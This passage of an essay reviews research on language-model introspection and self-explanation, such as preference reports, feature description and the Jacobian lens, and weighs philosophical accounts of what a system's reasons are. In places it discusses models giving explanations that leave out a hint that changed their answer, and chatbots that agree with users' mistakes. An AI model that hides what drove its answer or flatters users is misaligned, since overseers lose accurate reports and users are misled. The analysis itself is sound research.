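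The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference was 0.16 to 0.36. In both groups, the parts most important for the reports were in layer 38 of 64. The parts most important for the choices were in layer 38 in the accurate reporters and layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the inaccurate reporters store their preferences too late in the network for the parts that produce the reports to use them.

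The researchers tested this in two further ways. First, they switched on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task this restored. The models that reported accurately needed only an eighth to a twelfth as many parts to restore the same amount. Second, they trained a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, which reports its preferences poorly when all 40 of its layers are trained. Its reports were markedly more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers.

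This provides much of the evidence that a comparison with estimated weights cannot. It suggests that the reports are accurate at least partly because they draw on what drives the choices. But the shared parts could exist in a system that totals each flat's score or in one that compares flats one attribute at a time, so the evidence does not show that the model can accurately report which method it uses.

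The method also works better for groups of models than for single models, because the two sets of scores overlap. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right weights through a process unrelated to its choices. Their results come from simple, artificial preferences and mostly from one family of models. They also could not explain why two smaller models ended up giving reports somewhat opposite to their choices.

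### Training models to describe features

Li and colleagues judged models' reports against the findings of interpretability research. In one task, models had to say what activates a given feature of Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers took existing labels for some of its features, such as "city names", and fine-tuned several models to produce the right label. Each model received the feature's pattern of activation in its input, in place of a word. The researchers then tested the models on 1,550 held-back features and on whole internal states, which had no labels.

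The first column of figures gives the average score for agreement with the existing labels, judged by a language model. The second gives the correlation, multiplied by 100, between the activity the descriptions predicted and the actual activity.

| What produced the description | Agreement with labels of features | Predictions about whole internal states |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, a copy of the model described | 76.2 | 49.7 |
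| Llama-3-8B, a close relative | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another close relative | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger relative | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, a model from another family | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| The label of the most similar feature in the training set | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The copy of Llama-3.1-8B did better than a larger model and one from another family, and Li and colleagues conclude from this that models have privileged access to their own internals. But similarity seems to explain the advantage, as it did for judgements about language. The copy's two close relatives did about as well as it did on features, and one of them did about as well on whole states. Li and colleagues also found that models explained features better the more they resembled the model the features came from.

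The advantage may come largely from a shared internal format. The activations of Qwen3-8B and the larger Llama differ in size from those of the model described, so both had to learn a translation. When Li and colleagues trained the translation in advance, the larger Llama's agreement with the labels rose from 63.9 to the 74.1 in the table.

Calling these descriptions self-reports also stretches the term. Li and colleagues left the original model unchanged and fine-tuned a copy to describe it. The copy received each activation pattern as an input, which is more like a person learning to read scans of her own brain than noticing what she is thinking. The training labels were also an observer's account, so if a feature that also responds to hares was labelled "rabbit", training would reward the copy for repeating the mistake. Still, the copy did more than repeat the labelling method's errors,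 since its descriptions of features held out of training predicted their activity slightly better than the existing labels did.

In the other two tasks, models learned to predict what would happen to an answer if researchers replaced an internal state or removed part of the prompt, such as a hint. Li and colleagues report an advantage for self-explanation in these tasks too. The hint task is a useful addition to the earlier studies because researchers ask the model directly whether the hint made a difference and check the reply by removing the hint.

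### Which representations a model can put into words

Models may be able to report some of their internal states and not others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces a method called the Jacobian lens for finding the ones that a model is ready to put into words. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations affects the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. They averaged these effects over a thousand texts to get a table of numbers, or matrix, called J. If h stands for the activations in that layer, and W for the matrix that turns the final layer into scores for words, then apart from a rescaling step, the lens computes

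scores for words = W × J × h.

The words with the highest scores are those that the activations tend to make the model say, now or later, across many contexts.

In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. It wrote only the numbers, but as it counted, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", neither of which was in the prompt. At any moment, only a few of the patterns the lens detects were strongly active, and most of the model's features lay outside the space these patterns make up. When the researchers suppressed this space, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

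Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to the difference between a plan that a person can describe and the processes that adjust her posture while she reads. The distinction also resembles Ericsson and Simon's account of thinking aloud. If language models have a similar division, they might report intermediate results fairly well but have to guess about the operations that produced them. Haiku's explanation of its addition would fit this pattern, but that is a conjecture, and the lens has not shown it.

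The lens also does not show that a model would report these states correctly. It identifies what a model is disposed to say, and a model can have the concept "done" available without being able to report truthfully that it was tracking its progress. The method is noisy in roughly the first third of the network, and in its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token.

### What training for self-explanation changes

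*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists "introspective interpretability", in which models interpret themselves, among six orientations in interpretability research. Much of this approach's promise depends on training models to explain themselves better. Such training could improve a model's access to its internal states, teach the model a theory of itself that happens to be true, or change the model until its explanation becomes true.

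Plunkett and colleagues took the models that had learned the 100 choosers' preferences, showed each model the correct weights for half of the choosers, and then asked about the other half. The correlation between reported and estimated weights rose from 0.54 to 0.74 for GPT-4o and from 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. The weights were random, so the models could not have inferred Thor's from Macbeth's. They are therefore unlikely to have simply acquired a theory of what the choosers want. They may have learned to make better use of information they already had, or just to give the kind of answer the question calls for, for instance by using negative weights more freely.

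The training also improved reports about choosers the models had never encountered, whose preferences they had to supply themselves. For GPT-4o, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71. This is encouraging because researchers want models to explain more than newly instilled preferences, but it is weaker evidence of access. If a model uses common sense about Jean Valjean to choose his cereal, it can use the same common sense to guess the weights. Giving another model the same training would help show whether it could guess the first model's weights equally well.

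Training sometimes seems to help a model make better use of an ability it already has. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that adding a single trained vector to Gemma's activations raised its detection of injected concepts by 75 percentage points, without increasing false alarms, on concepts not used in training. The same vector is added whatever the concept is, so it can hardly contain information about each one. It more likely makes the model readier to report a signal that was already there.

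A model's learned theory of itself can be accurate for as long as the mechanism it describes stays the same. To tell such a theory from access to the mechanism, researchers can test again, after the training, whether the model's reports depend on the mechanism. A model that has only learned that it cares about natural light will keep saying so after an intervention has made it indifferent to light.

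Training a model to explain itself can also change its other behaviour, because the same weights produce both. Li and colleagues ruled this out by leaving the original model unchanged and having a copy explain it, but this meant the model was not explaining itself. When a model does explain itself, researchers have to measure its behaviour again after the training, since its reports can become more accurate because its behaviour has changed to match them more closely.

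*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a method that produces such a change on purpose. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained it to behave differently in those situations. The lens now showed words such as "honest" and "integrity" while the model worked, and removing the corresponding patterns eliminated most of the improvement.

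Ward argued that a people's model of how their society should work can help shape what they do, and something similar seems to have happened here. If the language model now reports that it takes honesty into account, the report may well be accurate, because learning to make such reports helped make them true. The same report might have been false before the training, so its accuracy now is not evidence that the model discovered something about how it already worked.

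## Whether mechanisms or self-reports give a system's reasons

When a model reports that it took honesty into account, it seems to be giving a reason for what it wrote. To check the report, researchers need to know what would make it true. Tracing the network can show what caused the words, but a cause is not always a reason. If someone asks a friend why she resigned, even an accurate account of her neurons would not answer the question.

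### Othello's reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of reason, using Shakespeare's Othello, who kills his wife Desdemona because Iago has tricked him into thinking she is unfaithful.

- A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an act. Othello has none, because Desdemona is faithful (and infidelity would hardly justify murder anyway).
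- A motivating reason is the consideration in the light of which someone acts. Othello's is that Desdemona has been unfaithful, although this is false.
- An explanatory reason is whatever explains the act. One is the fact that Othello believes Desdemona has been unfaithful.

Othello's belief is a mental state, which is easy to confuse with what he believes. When deciding what to do, he thinks about what he believes Desdemona has done, not about his own state of mind. Some philosophers say that a falsehood cannot be a reason, so Othello has only an apparent one. Others, including Davidson, call mental states reasons, which the encyclopedia describes as a minority view today. These disagreements matter little here, because philosophers on all sides can say what Othello believes and ask whether he acted on that belief.

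A traced mechanism can supply explanatory reasons for a model's answer. There is often a normative reason for the answer too, namely that it is correct. Whether the model has a motivating reason is a harder question. From here on, "reason" means a motivating reason unless another kind is named.

### Causes inside the network

In the early 1960s, many philosophers thought that reasons could not be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they held that even the sentence "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not give a decision as the cause of his kneeling. Davidson did the most to overturn this view with his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (reprinted in his *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001).

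In Davidson's account, someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards acts of a certain kind and believes this act is one of them. Suppose a man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light. This also alerts a prowler he doesn't know about. His wish for light explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler, even though these are the same act. A reason therefore explains an act only under certain descriptions.

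Davidson's main argument concerns people who have more than one reason for an action. Suppose Carla hoovers at seven in the morning, knowing that she will be busy later and that the noise will annoy a neighbour she dislikes. Either reason could make sense of what she did, but she may have acted on only one. Davidson held that the reason she acted on is the one *because* of which she hoovered, and that his opponents had not explained this "because". If it is causal, it explains the difference between the reason she acted on and the one she merely had.

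Applied to a neural network, the argument might run:

1. A system's reason for an output is a cause of that output whose content counts in favour of it.
2. Interpretability research finds the causes of outputs inside a network and works out their content.
3. Therefore, interpretability research finds the system's reasons.

*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) develops a method along these lines. It uses a formal theory of reasons to calculate a "reason vector" for each neuron, which measures how strongly the neuron's activity supports a proposition, such as that a picture shows the digit 2. The paper reports that intervening on these vectors changes the output as expected, which is useful evidence about what a neuron contributes. But a neuron's activity could support a proposition without being a reason the network acts on, just as smoke is evidence of fire but isn't anyone's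 reason for anything until someone notices it.

The argument is also invalid as it stands. Premise 1 is that every reason is a cause with a favourable content, but the conclusion follows only if every such cause is a reason. Davidson himself gave a counterexample in a later essay, an instance of what philosophers call a deviant causal chain. A climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. He realises that he could do this by loosening his grip, and the thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. His desire and belief caused what happened and counted in favour of it, but he did not let go for that reason, or even intentionally.

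Dennett raised a different difficulty in *Content and Consciousness* (1969), where he distinguished personal from subpersonal explanation. If we say a woman pulled her hand off a hot stove because it hurt, we give a personal explanation, since it mentions something she felt and did. If we say impulses in her nerves moved her arm, we give a subpersonal one, since it concerns parts of her, and those impulses are not her reasons. The "ends in 6" feature that researchers found in Haiku seems, on the face of it, more like one of these impulses than like anything Haiku considered.

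Someone who thinks that mechanisms give the reasons can answer the first objection by requiring more than causation. Any sufficiently horrible thought would have loosened the climber's hands. If he had let go for a reason, his movements would have depended on the details of what he believed. For example, he would have untied a knot if he had thought he needed to. Researchers can look for this kind of dependence in a network. But Davidson doubted that anyone could complete the account. In 1963 he had hoped to state sufficient conditions for acting intentionally, and he later concluded that this was impossible without using the notion of intention itself.

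Dennett's distinction is harder to deal with, because subpersonal processes can also depend on details of the information they carry. A person's visual system uses shading to work out the shape of a cup, but shading is not her reason for reaching towards the handle. Finding the causes of behaviour therefore narrows down the possible reasons for it, but is not enough to identify them.

### Answers to the question "Why?"

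In *Intention* (1957), G. E. M. Anscombe approached reasons from the agent's side, describing intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. In her example, a man is moving his arm up and down and, when asked why, says that he is pumping water. He is pumping it to fill the tank of a house with poisoned water and kill the people inside. If someone asks why he is making a clicking noise and he replies that he hadn't noticed it, he rejects the question, and he is not making the noise intentionally.

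Anscombe thought an agent knows what he is doing without observing himself. She compared a shopper's list with a record kept by a detective who follows him. If the shopper buys margarine when his list has butter on it, the mistake is in what he bought, but if the detective writes down butter, the mistake is in the record. An agent's statement of what he is doing is like the shopper's list, because it is supposed to guide his conduct and not just describe it.

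Richard Moran extended this idea to other attitudes in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). If someone is asked whether she believes there will be a strike, she normally thinks about wages and the union, not about her own mind. Her answer commits her to a view about the strike. But a patient might accept from her therapist that she resents her brother, while seeing nothing in his conduct to resent. She can report the resentment as a fact about herself, but she cannot express it as her own view of his conduct. Freitag draws a similar contrast about reasons in *Reasons and ‘because’*. He argues that a speaker who gives her reason by saying "because it is raining" expresses her belief about the rain rather than describing that belief.

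These accounts suggest another argument:

1. An agent's reason is what counts in favour of the act from the agent's own point of view.
2. A sincere answer to "Why did you do that?" expresses this point of view.
3. Therefore, a sincere answer gives the agent's reason.

A sincere answer can cite something that made no difference. Carla may say, and believe, that she hoovered early because she would be busy later, when in fact she would have stayed in bed had the neighbour been away. The people who defended a photograph they had not chosen were sincere too. Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that models' explanations of their output are not really explanations, because they do not accurately reflect the mechanical process behind it. That standard is reasonable for claims about how a model works, but it is too strict for reasons, since no ordinary human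 answer describes the mechanical process in the speaker's brain. Carla's answer is wrong even by an ordinary standard, because being busy later made no difference to when she hoovered.

A follower of Moran can reply that Carla has authority over what she now takes to justify her act and what she intends to do, but not over the history of her decision. She also has to act in line with the reason she gives. If she says she is hoovering early because she will be busy later, and her afternoon appointment is then cancelled, she should stop hoovering or give a different reason. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* argues that people who state their reasons then tend to regulate their behaviour to fit them, whereas current systems that generate explanations of AI decisions do not.

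The philosopher Robert Brandom treats giving a reason as making a commitment, one the speaker can lose the right to if it conflicts with other things she has said. Muhammad uses this standard in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* to ask whether a language model that explains itself is giving reasons or only producing text that looks like reasons.

Within a conversation, a model's stated reason can influence what it writes next, because the words become part of its input. Outside the conversation, the stated reason usually doesn't constrain the model. The model that behaved better after researchers trained it to state ethical principles comes closer to regulating itself, although its later behaviour changed because of the training rather than because of its own statements.

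This reply preserves an important role for self-reports, but without the claim that they show why the agent acted. It therefore doesn't cover the case of a user who wants to know whether a hint changed a model's answer, because that user is asking how the model reached the answer.

### The interpretation that makes best sense

An interpreter need not choose between causes and statements. She can consider everything a system does and says, together with whatever is known about its insides, and ask which beliefs and aims would make the most sense of it. The argument for locating reasons there is:

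1. Acting for a reason means acting on beliefs and aims that make the act intelligible.
2. A system has the beliefs and aims that the best overall interpretation attributes to it.
3. Therefore, its reasons are the ones that the best overall interpretation cites.

This is attractive because it treats a self-report as evidence that an interpreter can overrule. In *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, Browning and Theunissen recommend a similar approach to language models that behave strangely. They borrow pragmatic, pluralist methods from social scientists, who have long had to decide whether puzzling behaviour in another culture is irrational or only unfamiliar.

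But if two interpretations are equally good, premise 2 implies that there is no fact about which one gives the reason. Suppose a chatbot often agrees with its users' mistakes. We could interpret it as treating users as well informed or as aiming to please them. Both interpretations predict that it will agree with a confident user. Their predictions differ when a user says she knows nothing about the subject and is only guessing, since her opinion is then poor evidence but agreeing with it might still please her. Further tests like this can remove some of the indeterminacy, but some may remain after every possible test. In those cases, an interpretationist has to accept that there is no fact about which interpretation gives the reason.

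In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) offers a way to avoid this result by changing premise 2. Dennett sometimes treats a system as an agent by definition if the intentional stance predicts it well. List instead treats the success of intentional explanations as evidence that the system really has the states they mention. He compares this to a driving licence, which is evidence that someone can drive but does not make them able to. On this reading, two equally good interpretations of the chatbot may only show that the evidence is incomplete. However, List's realist then needs an account of what it is for the chatbot to have one aim and not the other, and the causes of its behaviour are a sensible place to look for one.

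### Whether present systems have any reasons

These arguments all assume that the system has reasons. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, denies this for the opaque machine-learning models usually studied in explainable AI. He considers two families of views. Causal views require states that could ground a normative attitude, which means taking something to count in favour of an act, and he finds it unclear how such a model's states could do this. Interpretative views require a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs, and accurate answers to questions such as why a decision seemed a good one. He argues that neither the models nor the methods for explaining them meet these conditions.

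A general version of the argument, extended to language models, would be:

1. A system has reasons only if it has states with content and acts on them as an agent.
2. Present AI systems lack contentful states, or lack agency, or both.
3. Therefore, present AI systems have no reasons.

Premise 2 is open to dispute. List thinks there are good grounds for describing many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires, if beliefs are representations of how things are and desires of how things should be. He cites Levinstein and Herrmann's argument that a language model might well develop beliefs because an accurate picture of the world helps it predict text. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found neurons in language models that reliably encode places and dates. List answers the objection that such a system is only a device running an algorithm by arguing that a human being is also a biophysical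 system at one level of description and an agent at another.

*Against Coercion* (2026) says that current language models arguably already respond to reasons to some degree. It uses a weak standard, under which a system need only be able, in at least one alternative situation, to recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise and act on it. Whether a model meets this standard depends largely on what counts as recognising a reason. A model that changes its answer when a user supplies a good counterargument has responded to a reason, or perhaps only to a sentence that usually comes before a change of mind.

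A defender of Graff could accept that models have internal maps of the world and still deny that they take anything to count in favour of anything. This seems to be the central issue. Davidson, Anscombe and many others hold that someone who acts for a reason sees something to be said for the act. But the encyclopedia includes the objection that young children and animals may act for reasons although they lack the concepts to represent their acts as good. If a dog runs to the door because its owner is home, it is natural to say that the dog has a reason. Anyone who says so can't require a machine to make explicit judgements about reasons, but can still require it to have something that plays the part that attachment to its owner plays in the dog.

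Williams and colleagues call it highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have beliefs, goals or intentions. They also report Herrmann and Levinstein's proposal that the requirements for belief can be met to different degrees. If so, it is probably too simple to say that present systems have no reasons, but nobody has established that any of them has reasons in the full sense that Othello does.

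### What giving a reason would require

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) ask what an AI system would need to give reasons. In their introductory example, a bank rejects Lucie's mortgage application on the advice of a neural network. They point out that there are no reasons without content. If nothing in the system's workings is about Lucie's debts, her debts cannot be its reason for turning her down, even if a number in the input happens to match them.

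They also stress that one must ask which kind of reason someone wants. Lucie might want to know whether the decision was justified, what consideration it was based on, or how the calculation ran. An attribution graph could show perfectly how the calculation ran without helping her argue with the bank.

Cappelen and Dever do not think the system needs a particular internal structure. They favour externalist theories of content, on which what a state is about depends on its history and its relations to the world, as with Dennett's drinks machine in Panama. This is plausible for content, but content alone does not show what affected the decision. The system might represent both Lucie's debts and her postcode. The bank could find out which one mattered by resubmitting the application with one item changed, so researchers may not have to examine the network's internals. Still, if the debts mattered,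 something inside the system must make the decision depend on them.

In *From Responsibility to Reason‑Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue that such explanations matter for responsibility. They think a bank employee who acts on a system's advice can properly answer for the decision only if she knows enough about what the advice rests on, and that reasons are often the most suitable thing to tell her. Graff worries that talk of reasons will raise false expectations and lead people to rely on the systems too much. The causal explanation he proposes instead would serve the employee well in some cases. If she learns that changing only the postcode reverses the decision, she knows enough to object to it, whether or not the postcode was the system's "reason".

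### Three answers and what each view makes of them

The table applies the four views to Haiku's sum, an answer a model changed because of a hint it did not mention, and a model that learned to choose flats with high ceilings and correctly says so.

| Where the reasons are | 36 + 59 | The unmentioned hint | The trained preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the mechanism | The sum is near 92 and ends in 5 | The hint | The flat has high ceilings |
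| In the self-report | The ones make 15, so one carries over | The arguments in the written reasoning | The flat has high ceilings |
| In the best interpretation | 95 is the sum that the user asked for | Whichever makes better sense of the model's other answers | The flat has high ceilings |
| Nowhere | None | None | None, only a trained disposition |

For the sum, the mechanism is a better candidate for a reason than a nerve impulse, because "near 92 and ends in 5" favours 95. Haiku's explanation also supports the answer, but as a justification, since column addition shows that 95 is right whether or not Haiku used it. On the best interpretation, Haiku's reason is just the sum, not either account of the method. A bookkeeper who writes down 95 would give the same reason, and usually couldn't say how her brain retrieved the total.

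A more revealing example is a model that answers B to a multiple-choice question, but answers C if the user mentions thinking that the answer is C. The model may have taken the user's opinion as evidence. Or the letter C may have become more likely just because it appeared in the prompt, much as "ocean" and "moon" made students more likely to say "Tide". The opinion is a reason, rather than a mere cause, only in the first case. An experiment that only adds and removes the opinion cannot separate the two. Researchers could also try prompts in which the user says that the answer is certainly not C, or in which the opinion comes from someone who is always wrong. If the model still moves towards C, the opinion's content did not cause the change.

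The arguments in the written reasoning may also have had some influence. A hint can lead a model to write arguments for C, and those arguments can then lead it to answer C. The suggested answer of 4 led Haiku to a convenient cosine in the same way. The self-report would be incomplete and seriously misleading because it left out the hint, even though everything it cited had made a difference. People reason like this when they look for respectable reasons to do something they already want to do.

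With the trained preference, the mechanism, the report and the interpretation all identify the same consideration, so we cannot tell from this case which of them determines the model's reasons. The case also assumes that the mechanism responds to ceiling height, which a match between reported weights and choices does not prove. It does clarify the disagreement with those who think present systems have no reasons. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who is simply disposed to turn on radios and sees nothing good about doing so. This man seems not to act for a reason, and a model trained on random preferences could be like him. But Davidson counted even a man's lifelong yen to drink a can of paint as a favourable attitude, though the man never thinks it would be worth doing. If that yen gives him a reason, it is hard to see why the model's preference could not give it one, unless the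 model has no attitudes at all.

### A combined condition

A more promising condition draws on each of the first three views. A consideration is a system's reason for an output if the system represents the consideration and the representation influences the output because of its content. This keeps Davidson's requirement of a cause and Cappelen and Dever's requirement of content. It also lets an observer use a self-report as evidence without treating it as final.

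A state can have an effect without having it because of its content. In an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske, a soprano sings a word and her high note shatters a glass, which would have broken whatever the word meant. Williams and colleagues similarly distinguish a network's vehicle, such as a pattern of activation, from its content, the thing it represents. They report the requirement that a belief must drive behaviour appropriate to its content. Adding a pattern for bread to a model's activations might make the model write nonsense, which would show that the vehicle had an effect but not that its content mattered.

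List provides part of a test. In his account, a mental state is the difference-making cause of an action if the agent would not have performed the action without that state, and would still have performed it with that state in other similar circumstances. For example, an agent's intention to vote "yes" is such a cause of the agent raising an arm, but the exact state of the agent's neurons is not, because a slightly different one would have led to the same vote.

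The nervous climber can pass both parts of this test, since he would have kept hold of the rope without the dreadful thought and might tremble just as badly on the next mountain. The test therefore needs a third part, which checks whether changing the content changes the behaviour in the way the new content supports. The climber fails this part because he would have trembled in the same way at the thought of untying a knot. A hint that works only by making the letter C more likely also fails, since "certainly not C" would have the same effect. If the model discounts opinions from unreliable people and reverses its answer when a reliable person rejects C, the hint is plausibly its reason.

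For the trained preference, researchers would have to find the state that represents a flat's ceiling height, change it to represent a low ceiling, and see whether the model then rejected the flat. The evidence that choices and reports share parts of a network is encouraging but does not include this test.

The combined condition is too easy to meet because it ignores the difference between what a system acts on and what goes on in its parts. Changing an entry in Haiku's addition table changed the year in a citation just as the new content required, so the condition would count the entry's content as one of Haiku's reasons. It would also count the shading that a person's visual system uses to work out the shape of a cup as one of that person's reasons.

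One remedy is to require that the system be able to use the content for many different purposes. Evans thought that a belief must meet this requirement and that the rat's aversion to a food does not. Haiku's table entry was used in both sums and citations, but it served the same purpose in each. If Haiku could also use the state to say whether the total was divisible by 5, or to notice that a customer's bill must be wrong, there would be a stronger case for treating its content as one of Haiku's reasons. States can meet this requirement to different degrees, so some cases will be borderline, but it explains why "the user thinks it is C" is a better candidate for a reason than "6 and 9 give 5".

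### Whether the system must be able to report its reason

A simpler requirement would be that the system can report the consideration. Anscombe's question "Why?" seems to presuppose an agent who can answer it, and being able to report something is good evidence that it is available for other purposes. This requirement would also rule out Haiku's table entries if Haiku cannot report them, as its explanation suggests.

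But requiring that a system be able to report its reasons rules out too much. The dog at the door cannot report anything, yet it can still have a reason for what it does. Carla may be unable to admit, even to herself, that she hoovered out of spite, and spite could still be why she did it. The unmentioned hint raises the same problem for anyone overseeing a model. Suppose the model systematically defers to its users' opinions, weighs them by how expert the users seem, and cannot report that it does so. An auditor would want to say that the model has a reason it cannot disclose. Under the requirement, she would have to say that the user's opinion was not its reason, and a model could never be ignorant of its own reasons.

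Training provides a further argument against requiring that reasons be reportable. Removing Gemma's refusal pattern made it much better at reporting injected concepts, which suggests that training can suppress reports. If a reason had to be reportable, training a model not to mention a consideration could remove the reason even though every decision based on it stayed the same. Some evidence points the other way. The models that chose flats well but described their preferences badly seemed to store those preferences in later layers than the accurate reporters did, so the preferences may have been less available for other purposes too, not only for reports. If so, the requirement that a reason be available for many purposes already accounts for the difference, and a separate reporting requirement adds nothing.

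Reporting is part of giving a reason, which is different from having one. Lucie cannot dispute the claim that her debts are too high until someone makes it. The system's own statement can give her the reason if it comes from the same representation of her debts that led to the refusal. If the statement only repeats what banks usually cite, it may be right about her case and wrong about the next applicant's.
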